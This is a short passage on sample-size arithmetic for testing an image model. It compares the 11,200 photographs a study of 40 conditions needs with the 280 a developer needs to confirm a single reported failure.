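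A study of 40 conditions needs 11,200 photographs if it uses 140 with each condition and 140 without, or fewer if conditions for the same class share a baseline. A developer needs only 280 to confirm a single reported failure of that size.
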